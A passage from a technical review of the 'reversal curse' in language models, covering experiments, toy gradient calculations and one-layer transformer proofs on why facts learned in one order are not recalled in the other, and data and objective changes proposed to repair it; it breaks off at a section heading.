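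In another experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues used made-up categories to separate two kinds of reversal. The model could work out some reversed facts by combining other facts from training. Thinking helped a lot with these, even on a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. The model could get the others only by reversing the original sentence, and on these it did far worse with thinking than with the facts in the prompt. If the model had stored a reverse link that thinking could reach, thinking should have worked well on these questions too. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture and the next-token objective cause the failure, but they didn't vary either.

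Calderon and colleagues instead argue that thinking gives access to what is already stored. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of facts that weren't encoded. Their interpretation is probably right, but they had only shown that the forward fact was stored. Forward checking also depends on that fact, so it would produce the same difference. The results don't show which method GPT-5 used.

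### Do models misunderstand inverse relations?

Reverse questions often change the relation as well as the order. To get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A", a model has to know how "father" and "son" are related, and perhaps this is the knowledge it lacks.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, changed the relation without changing the order. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic text about invented people. For the people in the test, the text might include "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse relation but keeps the training order, because it gives A and asks for B. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the original relation but reverses the order.

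Under the best training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that changed only the relation. Their accuracy on questions about people was far lower whenever the order was reversed, peaking at about 50% for facts stated directly in the training text. The same gap appeared with symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to misunderstand. There was almost no gap for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

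The 95% doesn't prove that the models learned what "son" means, because a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by naming whoever followed A in the training text. Models trained on 2,000 groups of people did very well on these questions, but they almost always failed to complete the inverse statement when the prompt introduced two new people. Models trained on 10,000 groups, with enough variety in wording, completed 95% of the inverse statements about new people correctly. So these small models did learn the general rule, but this took more data than learning to answer questions about people in the training text.

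The comparison with symmetric relations is therefore the stronger evidence that order is the problem. The study covers only a few relations in text built from templates, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the gap between the two orders also appears in models pretrained on ordinary text. Larger models, though, can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, which is separate evidence that they understand inverse relations.

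### Learning how to retrieve a fact

A model can also score zero on a question about a fact it has learned well. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this by training two copies of a small model. In the first stage, one copy saw facts about invented countries only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on new facts, all written as statements.

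Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts tested. The researchers also tried a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen. The copy trained only on statements scored 0%, and the other scored 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the first copy. Earlier practice with other forms did help, even when it concerned different facts. The score on capitals was 90% after practice with currencies and 64% after practice with deliberately wrong capitals.

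The first copy had still stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues took the model's internal state just before the answer to "The capital of X is" and inserted it at the same point in the list entry, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so the inserted state mostly supplied a way of retrieving capitals, not the particular answer. The researchers also shifted this state during training, while the model was reading ordinary statements, towards the state that another form produces. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form that had previously failed, then rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, with no intervention during the test.

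When training states a fact in only one order, the evidence favours a missing reverse link over one that the model merely fails to reach. Jang and colleagues didn't test reversal, since all their prompts give the country and ask for the capital, which is the order of the training sentences. In their experiment, practising a form of request on some facts made it work for others, but this remedy fails for reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the same kind of practice with reverse questions about some people, and it didn't help them answer reverse questions about others.

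## Why does learning one order leave the other order untouched?

The evidence on invented facts suggests that a model trained on a fact in one order learns no association in the other. One explanation is that the next-token loss contains no term for the reverse prediction, so training never optimizes it. A rival explanation is that the failure comes from how transformers represent the people and things the facts describe.

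### Two tokens

Suppose that every training text is two tokens long, x₁ followed by x₂. The next-token loss on such a text is

$$L = -\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

Training on x₁ followed by x₂ lowers the loss by making x₁ likely at the start of a text and x₂ likely after x₁, which raises the product p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁). By the chain rule, this product equals p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂) in any consistent distribution. But a network computes the two products separately, and no term in the loss compares them. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network can therefore give the first product a high value and the second a low one.

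They generalise this to longer texts. A text of D tokens can be split in D! orders, which is already 120 for five tokens. Let σ₀ be the order that training uses and σ a different one. A model suffers from the factorisation curse if

$$\prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

Here σ(t) is the position of the token that the model predicts at step t, and σ(<t) stands for the positions it already knows. Read literally, this convicts nearly every trained network, since two products computed separately will hardly ever agree to the last decimal. The useful part is what Kitouni and colleagues add to it, that a model may be optimal in the training order and still do badly in another. They give the example of a database of footballers that lists each name before the player's attributes. A model could memorise it perfectly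 and still invent names when someone asks for players of a certain nationality. (They also trained models on objectives that cover many orders, which reduced the failure.)

### One training step

A next-token model can be as simple as a table of scores. For six tokens, A to F, the table has one row for each token just read and one column for each possible next token. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score in the row and divides each result by the sum of the results. If all the scores start at zero, each token has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.167, of coming next, whichever token was just read.

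Now train on "A then B" for one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1. The loss that matters is −log p(B | A). Its slope is p − 1 for B's score in row A, and p for each of the other scores in that row, where p is the current probability of the token concerned. The step moves each score against its slope, so B's score rises by 1 − 0.167 = 0.833 and the other five fall by 0.167. The new probability of B after A is

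$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.833}}{e^{0.833} + 5e^{-0.167}} = \frac{2.301}{2.301 + 4.232} = 0.352$$

The probability of A after B depends only on row B. No score from that row enters the loss on "A then B", so the slope there is zero and the row keeps its six zeros:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{e^{0}}{6e^{0}} = 0.167$$

A second training step raises the probability of B after A to 0.542, and further steps move it towards 1. The probability of A after B stays at 0.167 however long training lasts.

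Training on other pairs in both orders doesn't help the model predict A from B, because "C then D" and "D then C" change only rows C and D. Training on another text that starts with B makes A less likely. One step on "B then E" raises E's probability in row B and lowers A's from 0.167 to 0.130. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemini, which scored below chance on reversals because it favored the names it had learned to predict.

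The table does contain the reversed fact in one sense. If all six tokens are equally likely to open a text, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each one came before B by comparing the entries in column B. After the first training step, A's share is 0.352 / (0.352 + 5 × 0.167), or about 0.30, against 0.14 for each of the others. But a model that has to continue "B is" uses row B, which doesn't identify A. A model that proposes candidates and checks each one forwards is in effect using column B.

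### A theorem about one-layer transformers

A transformer is more complicated than this table, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that a simplified one-layer version behaves the same way. Their sentences have three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the two arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. The training set gives some pairs in both orders and others in only one. Let M be the size of the vocabulary, N the number of training sentences, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. After enough steps, the probability of the right answer to a trained sentence is at least

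$$1 - (M-1)\left(\frac{M \eta t}{N}\right)^{-c}$$

for some positive constant c, so it approaches 1. For the order missing from the training set, the probability of the right answer never exceeds 1/M, which is what a random guess would achieve.

The proof multiplies the embeddings by the matrices that turn them into output scores, which gives a single M × M table. It also assumes that the last token of the prompt doesn't attend to itself. In the prompt "A →", the last token can then attend only to A, so the prediction depends only on A's row of the table. A training step on "A → B" therefore changes only that row. If B never opens a training sentence, its row keeps its starting values, which the proof sets to zero.

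The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Each entity is a single token that shares nothing with any other, and training acts directly on the merged table. The arrow has no effect, so "A →" and "A ←" lead to the same predictions. Such a network can't express the idea that one relation is the inverse of another, so it can't learn this from pairs shown in both orders. The theorem shows that next-token training can leave the reverse order completely untouched, but it shows this for a network too simple to generalise.

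Zhu, Huang and colleagues relax some of this in a second model, in which each token is a fixed random vector and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy. All pairs share the matrix Θ, so a step on "A then B" can in principle change the score of A after B. In a space with many dimensions, however, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and little of the change spills over. The researchers prove that

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

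where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the one reversed pair left out of training, and ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss a thousandfold would leave the reverse loss at no less than 93% of its starting value.

A symmetric Θ would remove the problem, because the scores in the two directions would be identical. But a loss that pushed the model towards symmetry could also teach it "tall is John" from "John is tall".

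Merging the matrices could itself have caused the result, since real transformers train them separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the output and value matrices separate and lets the relation affect the prediction, but it fixes the attention and assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". After training on forward facts alone, the network still gives the right source the same score as every other source. The same network gets the reversal right once the data also include sentences that map each name to itself, which shows that it can store the reverse link.

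None of these proofs covers a network with many layers, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested some. They trained 24-layer transformers on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models reproduced the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals. The result held with 12 or 48 layers and with names of two or three tokens. In the 24-layer model, the scores for one token following another were close to zero in the missing direction, as in the table.

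The same mathematics predicts a failure that involves no reversal. A one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in separate sentences doesn't learn that A leads indirectly to C, even though both steps run forwards. The deep models failed at this too. The theorem therefore describes a model that learns exactly the predictions it is trained to make, whatever their direction. Left-to-right training on facts stated in only one order leaves out many predictions, including the reverse order.

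The deep models did complete unseen chains when the three names in a chain shared a token, as in "A 7", "B 7" and "C 7". A model can solve these by copying the shared token, so their success hardly counts as deduction. But it shows that learning can spread to untrained predictions when names share parts.

### When the two directions share weights

Real networks use the same weights for millions of facts, so a training step on "A is B" could change the answer to a question about B. Still, some evidence suggests they store facts rather like the table does. Berglund and colleagues cite research on factual recall that describes facts as directed key–value pairs in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They call this circumstantial evidence for the curse. The influence estimates by Grosse and colleagues also suggest that facts are stored in one direction.

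Sharing weights isn't enough by itself, because it matters which predictions share them. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, show this for a one-layer model trained to fill in masks. The support that a visible B gives to A at a masked position is the product of two numbers:

$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and α is the attention from masked position i to B at position j. With the position encodings most current models use, word order affects α but not Y. Learning to fill in "[blank] is B" therefore strengthens the same link used to fill in "B is [blank]". Under some idealised statistical assumptions, Jeon and colleagues also prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated, so the model can usually still use the link.

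A next-token model can store links independently of position. But training it on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B, while answering the reverse question requires the link from B to A. Storing links independently of position helps with the reverse question only if some training example requires the model to predict A from B.

That doesn't settle the matter, because *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports next-token models that do more than strengthen links one by one. The models were 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people, with facts such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". For half of the families, the training data left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. The models still learned who the parents' sons and daughters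 were, and the test asked for the missing parents.

The remaining facts link spouses or siblings, or lead from parent to child, so the model has to use at least one fact in reverse to get from a child to a parent.

All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly, but their ability to answer questions about missing parents depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages memorising facts one at a time. Every model with weak weight decay failed. Some with strong weight decay also failed, but others answered nearly all the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues compared one model that scored above 98% with another that scored below 40%. The lower score is close to guessing, because the shared surname identifies the family and each family has only three possible fathers.

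In the successful model's middle layers, each relation could be captured by a matrix between two people's vectors. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a good approximation of the one for "wife". The researchers then edited the models by training a single layer on one new fact, that a certain woman had a different husband. In models with this structure, the new husband's wife and children usually changed to match. In the others, the edit succeeded, but these related facts almost never changed, and unrelated facts were more likely to be damaged. So in models with this structure, learning a fact in one order usually changed the answer in the other, even though these were left-to-right networks with an ordinary next-token objective.

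This contradicts a conclusion in *RECALL* (2025) that no number of examples can teach a model to reverse facts under the next-token loss. *RECALL* trained an eight-layer transformer on three-part facts, including examples of reversal, and the model scored zero on the reversals left out of training. This result supports only the claim that those examples weren't enough.

It is less clear why Kim's models succeeded where others failed. Strong weight decay can't be the whole answer. In the usual version of the optimiser that both groups used, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay setting. At the reported settings, that is 0.9% for Zhu, Huang and colleagues, whose models failed, and at most 0.18% for Kim and colleagues. The families also differ from most test data in that each person appears on both sides of many facts. When a model fails a question about a parent,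 it has already had plenty of training on both reading about and naming the people involved.

Seeing most facts in both orders doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to reverse the rest. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. They trained a next-token model from scratch on 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences, leaving out only the reversals of 200 facts, and it still scored close to zero on those reversals. Family facts also constrain one another, since a husband's son is usually his wife's son as well, and this may have made a general structure easier to learn. Even so, models with identical settings but different random starts gave different results.

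### The binding explanation

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that transformers fail to reverse facts because they don't represent a concept as one thing. The binding problem is an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a mind or brain combines separate pieces of information into a single object. Someone who reads "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Daphne Barrington" recognises the same woman in both sentences, but a transformer may have to learn to recognise her separately at the start and at the end of a sentence.

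Wang and Sun identify two weaknesses. The first is inconsistency: the model represents a concept differently depending on whether it is the subject or the object of a fact. This is plausible given how a transformer works. When a name appears in the input, the network combines its tokens into an internal state that helps predict what follows. To output the name, the network needs a state that makes the name's first token likely. The next-token loss doesn't require these two states to resemble each other. The second weakness is entanglement. The representations of different concepts overlap, so learning a change to one also disturbs others.

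The paper reports experiments that support both conjectures, then describes a new design to address them. This model follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the internal representation of a missing piece of input rather than the piece itself. For a fact about Barrington, the target would be the network's representation of the film rather than the tokens of its title. If the network uses the same representation when it reads about the film, what it learned when the film was the answer can carry over to questions that begin with the film.

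This model overcame the reversal curse without specially prepared data, and it reversed facts even more successfully when the researchers added memory layers designed to keep concepts separate. The researchers had changed what the model predicts, but it still processed its input in one direction, so earlier positions couldn't draw on later ones. This suggests that one-directional processing alone doesn't cause the curse.

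### Where the explanations disagree

The lookup table fits both explanations. All the model's information about B as a subject is in B's row, and all its information about B as an answer is in B's column, with no connection between the two. This separation is an extreme case of inconsistency, and it is also why the gradient doesn't update row B. To choose between the explanations, we need cases in which they predict different results.

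If the missing training signal fully explained the failure, a model would never reverse a fact unless training had made it predict that source from that target. The successful models of Kim and colleagues and of Wang and Sun both count against this. If representation were the full explanation, a model with consistent and separate concepts should be able to reverse facts. But the random-vector model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues provably fails to, even though it uses the same vector for a token in either position and its vectors barely overlap. In fairness to Wang and Sun, that model has no layers in which it could learn reversal as a general operation, so good representations may be necessary without being sufficient.

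Coda-Forno and colleagues tested how much the training signal matters in models that learned to reverse facts by filling in masks. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, a model that reads in both directions answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, and a left-to-right model trained to restore masked sentences answered 45.0%. When the researchers never masked the source, so that the models never had to predict it from the target, reversal accuracy fell to 0%, as it did on two other datasets. This is strong evidence that masked training enables reversal mainly by training models to make that prediction.

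On the 1,000-entity dataset, masking only the source was enough to teach the left-to-right model the reverse link. The model that reads in both directions didn't learn it reliably this way and also needed training to predict the target. A table would have learned the link from masked sources alone. In these experiments, the missing signal is necessary, but how well the learning carries over to a new question depends on the network.

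The explanations also differ on what a successful model should look like inside. If success comes from binding, a fact and its reversal should share a representation, or at least be connected in a consistent way. If it comes from extra training signal, the model could store them as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states from which their masked models produced answers in each direction, and found that a fact and its reversal were far apart. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reversal. For the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact. For the model that reads in both directions, it mostly confused that step with steps to other facts about the same source. The test could have missed a more complicated, non-linear connection, but the results suggest that the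 models store the two facts separately.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their successful next-token model, where one matrix served both directions and editing a fact in one direction changed the answer in the other. A model's weights thus seem able to produce a reversed answer in two ways. Training can add the reverse link as a second fact, or the network can develop a structure from which the reverse follows. The missing-signal explanation fits the first case well, and the binding explanation fits the second better. Editing could also directly test which of the two occurs in Wang and Sun's model. If the model has bound each concept into one thing, changing a fact in one direction should change the answer in the other.

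## Can different training data repair it while the objective stays the same?

The simplest way to teach a next-token model the reverse of a fact is to state the fact in both orders. The small models of Zhu, Liu and colleagues showed almost no reversal gap for people's jobs, which their training text stated both ways. But for a large training set, someone has to produce the missing sentences. Many facts are so rare that they may appear only once, and therefore in only one order, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. So researchers have looked for ways to change the data automatically while the model still learns by predicting the next token.

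### Training on backwards text

In reverse training, Golovneva and colleagues use every text twice, once as written and once reversed, and shuffle the two versions together. The crudest method reverses the order of the tokens, which also scrambles any word made of several tokens. The other methods keep larger pieces intact, as in this example, shortened from the researchers' own.

| Method | Training text |
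|---|---|
| None | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Reverse the words | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Reverse the words but keep names intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Reverse random segments | York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse, New / born / Cruise was |

The slashes stand for a special marker between segments. The program cuts each text in new places every time the model trains on it.

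In the reversed versions the mother's name comes first, so the model has to predict "Cruise" from it, which the original sentence never requires. The model must then use what it learned from the reversed text to answer questions in normal English. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language and expect knowledge to carry over, as it does between human languages.

The first test of reverse training used 10,000 pairs of code names. The training data contained every pair in forward order and half of them in reverse order too. After ordinary training, a small transformer scored 0% on the missing reversals, despite having seen 5,000 reversed pairs. Reverse training with names kept intact raised the score to 100%. Reversing the order of individual words gave 95.8% when the names had two words, but only 2.0% when they had five, probably because the model had learned to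 write the names backwards and struggled to restore their word order. Reversing the order of random segments worked well if the segments could be at least as long as a name.

In tests on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people, what the model could recall depended on how the training text was reversed. After word reversal, a model that received all six facts about a person could give the surname 99.3% of the time but never the full name. When the reversal kept names intact, the model gave the full name 99.0% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time, because it had learned to write the surname only after the first names. No version could identify a person from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the facts, and Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learns to predict it from all of them together.

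### Equal data and equal compute

Reversing every text doubles the number of tokens, so a fair comparison depends on whether data or computation is limited. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in both directions. They compared it with one model trained on the same trillion tokens in the normal order only, and with another trained on two trillion tokens, which took as much computation as reverse training. To test reversal, they gave the models the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child.

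| Training | Right child on first try | Right child within ten tries | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order, 1 trillion tokens | 0.8% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Normal order, 2 trillion tokens | 0.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Both directions, random segments | 1.6% | 6.6% | 48.8 |
| Both directions, mostly word reversal | 3.6% | 10.4% | 47.6 |

Reversing random segments raised the benchmark average by 1.3 points with equal data but lowered it by 0.6 points with equal compute. A developer who has run out of text might benefit from reverse training, but one who still has fresh text would do slightly better on these benchmarks by using that instead. The gains on reversal are large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Even in the forward direction, none of these small models named more than 1.6% of the parents on the first try.

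Fine-tuning gave much clearer results. Golovneva and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on sentences about invented people that put the name first. When they gave it a description and asked for the name, the model scored 0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 89.7% after reversal that kept names intact, and 99.0% after reversal of random segments. Recalling a description from a name was harder when the training sentences put the description first. Keeping names intact barely helped, because the method still broke up the description, which is a long phrase. But reversing random segments of up to 25 tokens raised the score from 4% to 70%.

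All of this required reversing the sentences about the new people. The 1.4-billion-parameter model with mostly word-reversed pretraining had processed a trillion backwards tokens, but when the researchers fine-tuned it on new facts in the normal way, it scored 0.0% on names and 0.3% on descriptions. Learning many reversed facts in pretraining had not taught it to reverse new ones. *DiffER* (2026) similarly objects that data augmentation in general can fix particular cases but doesn't extend reliably to new relations or more complex combinations.

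### Moving whole phrases

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, first checked whether word order was the problem. They trained LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, on facts about 1,513 real celebrities and parents, using four wordings, and tested each version with eight kinds of question. After training on "A's father is B" or "A's mother is B", the model correctly answered over 92% of questions such as "Whose child is A?", which change the relation but keep the order. On questions that gave the parent and asked for the child, it scored between 2% and 10%, whichever relation they named. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in small models trained on synthetic text, and the LLaMA-7B results show that it also appears in a model that has learned ordinary language.

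Reversing single tokens hardly helped here either. Guo and colleagues therefore had a second language model, Vicuna-13B, divide each sentence into names and short phrases. Each time a sentence came up in training, they kept these chunks in order, reversed them or shuffled them, with equal probability, and put tags around the reversed and shuffled versions. Accuracy in naming Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities from their descriptions rose from 0% to 100%.

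The method also worked on Berglund and colleagues' instructions that put the answer before the question. Accuracy on prompts in the reverse order rose from 3% to 87%. On prompts in the training order it fell from 100% to 90%, possibly because the model trained on that order only a third of the time. Reverse accuracy was much lower when the chunks weren't chosen by meaning, at 52% with chunks of exactly five words and 10% with single words.

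### Writing out the inferences

The missing sentences can also be ordinary English. Lampinen and colleagues had found that Gemini 1.5 Flash reverses facts almost perfectly when they are in its prompt, so they used prompts to produce new training data. One prompt gave a language model a single sentence and asked for everything that followed from it, with examples such as rewriting "trillips are taller than zax" as "zax are shorter than trillips". Another contained the entire training set and asked what followed from one document given all the others. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini on the original texts and the generated ones.

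On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about the level Gemini reached with the facts in its prompt. On the larger structure of made-up categories, the fine-tuned model often did better than the prompted one, but it still struggled with categories that had only one fact in the training data.

How the sentences were grouped also mattered. Lampinen and colleagues got better results when they split the augmented documents and trained on each sentence separately. They suggest that if a fact and its reversal appear in the same document, the model can predict the second from the first, so training does little to store the second in its weights. Including both orders in a document may therefore not be enough.

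With this method, a model is given the fact in a prompt and reverses it before training. The reversed version is then included in the training data, so the fine-tuned model can answer the reverse question without having to reverse the fact itself.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences that connect a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. The idea comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which used it for questions that require two facts, such as getting from A to C after learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model can combine such facts if its training data include identity sentences, but not otherwise. The sentences bring the model's representation of B as an answer closer to its representation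 of B as a subject. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to a lack of this kind of consistency.

Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about a one-layer transformer. We can picture its weights as a table with four blocks. In our example, the table covers a set of married couples that includes Alice and Bob.

| | Network reads a wife's name | Network reads a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Network writes a wife's name** | Identity (Alice to Alice) | Reverse fact (Bob to Alice) |
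| **Network writes a husband's name** | Forward fact (Alice to Bob) | Identity (Bob to Bob) |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob in the lower left block. Naming Bob's wife requires a link from Bob to Alice in the upper right block. The first theorem shows that forward facts alone leave that block without any useful information. The second shows that adding identity sentences for all the names to the training data gives Alice a higher score than any other name, including Bob's own.

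The loss on these sentences does not require a link from Bob to Alice. The link comes from a side effect of gradient descent, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analysed for a similar network in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. When the network's output and value matrices are separate, training tends towards a combined matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This sum tends to be small when a matrix consists of a few simple patterns.

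A simplified version with one couple shows why this matters. Let l be the strength of the forward link, f and m the strengths of the two identity links, and g the strength of the reverse link. The nuclear norm is then

$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix} f & g \\ l & m \end{pmatrix}\right\|_* = \sqrt{f^2+g^2+l^2+m^2+2\,|fm-gl|}$$

If the data contain only the forward fact, we can set l = 1 and f = m = 0. The norm is then 1 + |g|, so any reverse link makes it larger, and the best value is g = 0. If identity sentences also force f and m up to 1, the norm is √5, or about 2.24, without a reverse link, but only 2 when g = 1. The simplest matrix now treats Alice and Bob as interchangeable, and the relation in the question determines which of the two names to write. (The full proof must also deal with terms that all the couples share.)

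The theorems depend on strong assumptions. Every name is a single token with a vector perpendicular to all the others, and the network always attends equally to the name and the relation. The vector for the identity relation is zero. The vectors for "wife" and "husband" are exact opposites, so whatever the network learns about "husband" applies to "wife" with the sign flipped, and it doesn't have to learn what "wife" means. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised form of patterns in real word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The assumption is therefore a reasonable guess about a pretrained model, but it already includes much of what a model needs to know to reverse a relation.

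### Does "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" give away the answer?

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 couples, made by randomly pairing real first names. After training on forward facts alone, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions. With an identity bridge, it answered about 50% of them. A test with parents and children gave a similar result.

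However, the bridge that worked was not "The name of Alice is Alice". With sentences of that kind the model never learned the reverse facts, and for around 60% of the men it named the man himself as his own wife. The successful version used question-and-answer forms of these sentences:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

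The test then asked for the wife of Bob. Ma and colleagues say that they did not reverse the training data, which is literally true because none of these sentences puts Bob before Alice. A human reader also learns nothing from the second sentence about whom Alice married. But that sentence trains the model to answer a question about someone's wife with "Alice". It differs from the test question only in saying "Alice's husband" instead of "Bob", and the first sentence teaches the model that these are the same man. The data therefore supply the reverse relation, except that they describe Bob instead of naming him, and the model has to replace the description with his name.

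Ma and colleagues' own theory supports this reading. They prove that their simplified reversal task with an identity bridge is equivalent to a kind of inference that needs no reversal. For example, if a model learns that people who live in Paris speak French, it can infer that a new resident of Paris speaks French. In the reversal task, "is named Bob" corresponds to living in Paris, and "has Alice as his wife" corresponds to speaking French. The model learns both facts about "Alice's husband" but only the first about "Bob", and has to infer the second.

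That is still a real inference, and forward facts alone didn't produce it. But it is a smaller step than getting from "Alice's husband is Bob" to "Bob's wife is Alice" unaided, and it proved fragile. The model can learn the second sentence by copying, because the answer is already in the question. It learned this shortcut within a few training steps, and the shortcut kept competing with the reverse facts. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names.

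Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which pushes training further towards a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 55% at the best weight decay setting and 12% at half that strength. Kim and colleagues' successful next-token models also needed strong weight decay, so the same preference for a small nuclear norm may have helped there too.

### Costs and false reversals

These methods have drawbacks besides longer training. Golovneva and colleagues' program for finding names was so slow that they used it on only 5% of the reversed pretraining data and reversed the rest word by word. Guo and colleagues' method requires a 13-billion-parameter model to divide every sentence. Lampinen and colleagues' broader prompt includes the whole training set each time, which is feasible for a few thousand documents but not for trillions of tokens. The successful identity bridge uses eight training examples for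 each couple instead of one, and someone must know the inverse of every relation and check that it has only one answer. For example, "The child of Alice's mother is Alice" is misleading if Alice has a brother.

Data repairs can also teach false reversals. "Alice likes Bob" implies that Bob is liked by Alice, but not that Bob likes Alice. Jeon and colleagues warn that a test which simply swaps the names may reward a model for reversing too much. Reverse training has this problem because it reverses the order of the words, turning "Alice likes Bob" into "Bob likes Alice". Golovneva and colleagues expect the model to recognise backwards text from its syntax. That should be easy for "New York in born was Cruise", but the only clue in "Bob likes Alice" would be a full stop at the start. Tags around the reversed text, as in Guo and colleagues' method, would make the difference clear. The main experiments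 for these two methods don't test for false reversals.

Written inferences are safer in this respect because they change the relation along with the order. In their test with nonsense words, Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini on data in which femp were more dangerous than glon, then had it choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more". Adding inferences to the training data improved its choices, so it wasn't merely learning that the two words belong together. The inferences must be correct, though, because the model would learn a mistake just as readily.

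The mechanism behind the identity bridge, a preference for simple weights, can also produce false links. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on facts about fictitious people, such as which programming language people in each country use. The training data included both facts for a fifth of the people and only the country for the rest. The models tended to extend the pattern to everyone else, although country and programming language have no real connection. Llama 3 8B, for example, usually ranked the expected programming language first or second among ten candidates.

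### Does the objective still deserve blame?

All these repairs use the ordinary next-token loss, so that loss doesn't prevent a model from answering reverse questions. But reverse training is weak evidence for keeping the objective. Predicting the next word of a backwards text is the same as predicting the previous word of the original, so we could equally call it a second objective, with the opposite factorisation order. Masked fine-tuning, which places a copy of the text with gaps before the full text, is also hard to classify as a change to the data or to the objective.

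The inferences in Lampinen and colleagues' data are ordinary sentences in normal order, and they show that a model can learn a fact in both directions through left-to-right prediction when the training texts state it both ways. The identity bridge is some evidence that a model can also infer a reverse answer from sentences that never put the two names in that order, if the other sentences and the training settings favour it. The next-token objective therefore leaves the reverse direction unlearned only when the data state the fact one way and the network doesn't generalise from them.

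## Do models trained to fill gaps from both sides escape it?

The data repairs keep next-token prediction and add the training sentences it needs. Researchers have also tried changing what the model has to predict while keeping the same sentences. Masked training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" sometimes hides the name and leaves the title visible. The model then has to predict the composer's name from the title, even if every training text puts the name first.

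Two studies from 2023 gave early evidence that such models might escape the reversal curse. Wu, Yang and Wang reported that BERT, a 2018 model trained to restore masked words, was immune to it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned language models with attention in both directions, which reduced the curse when they were tested on Berglund and colleagues' invented people. Both studies hid a fixed share of the tokens, a choice that later proved very important.

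### The same data with a different objective

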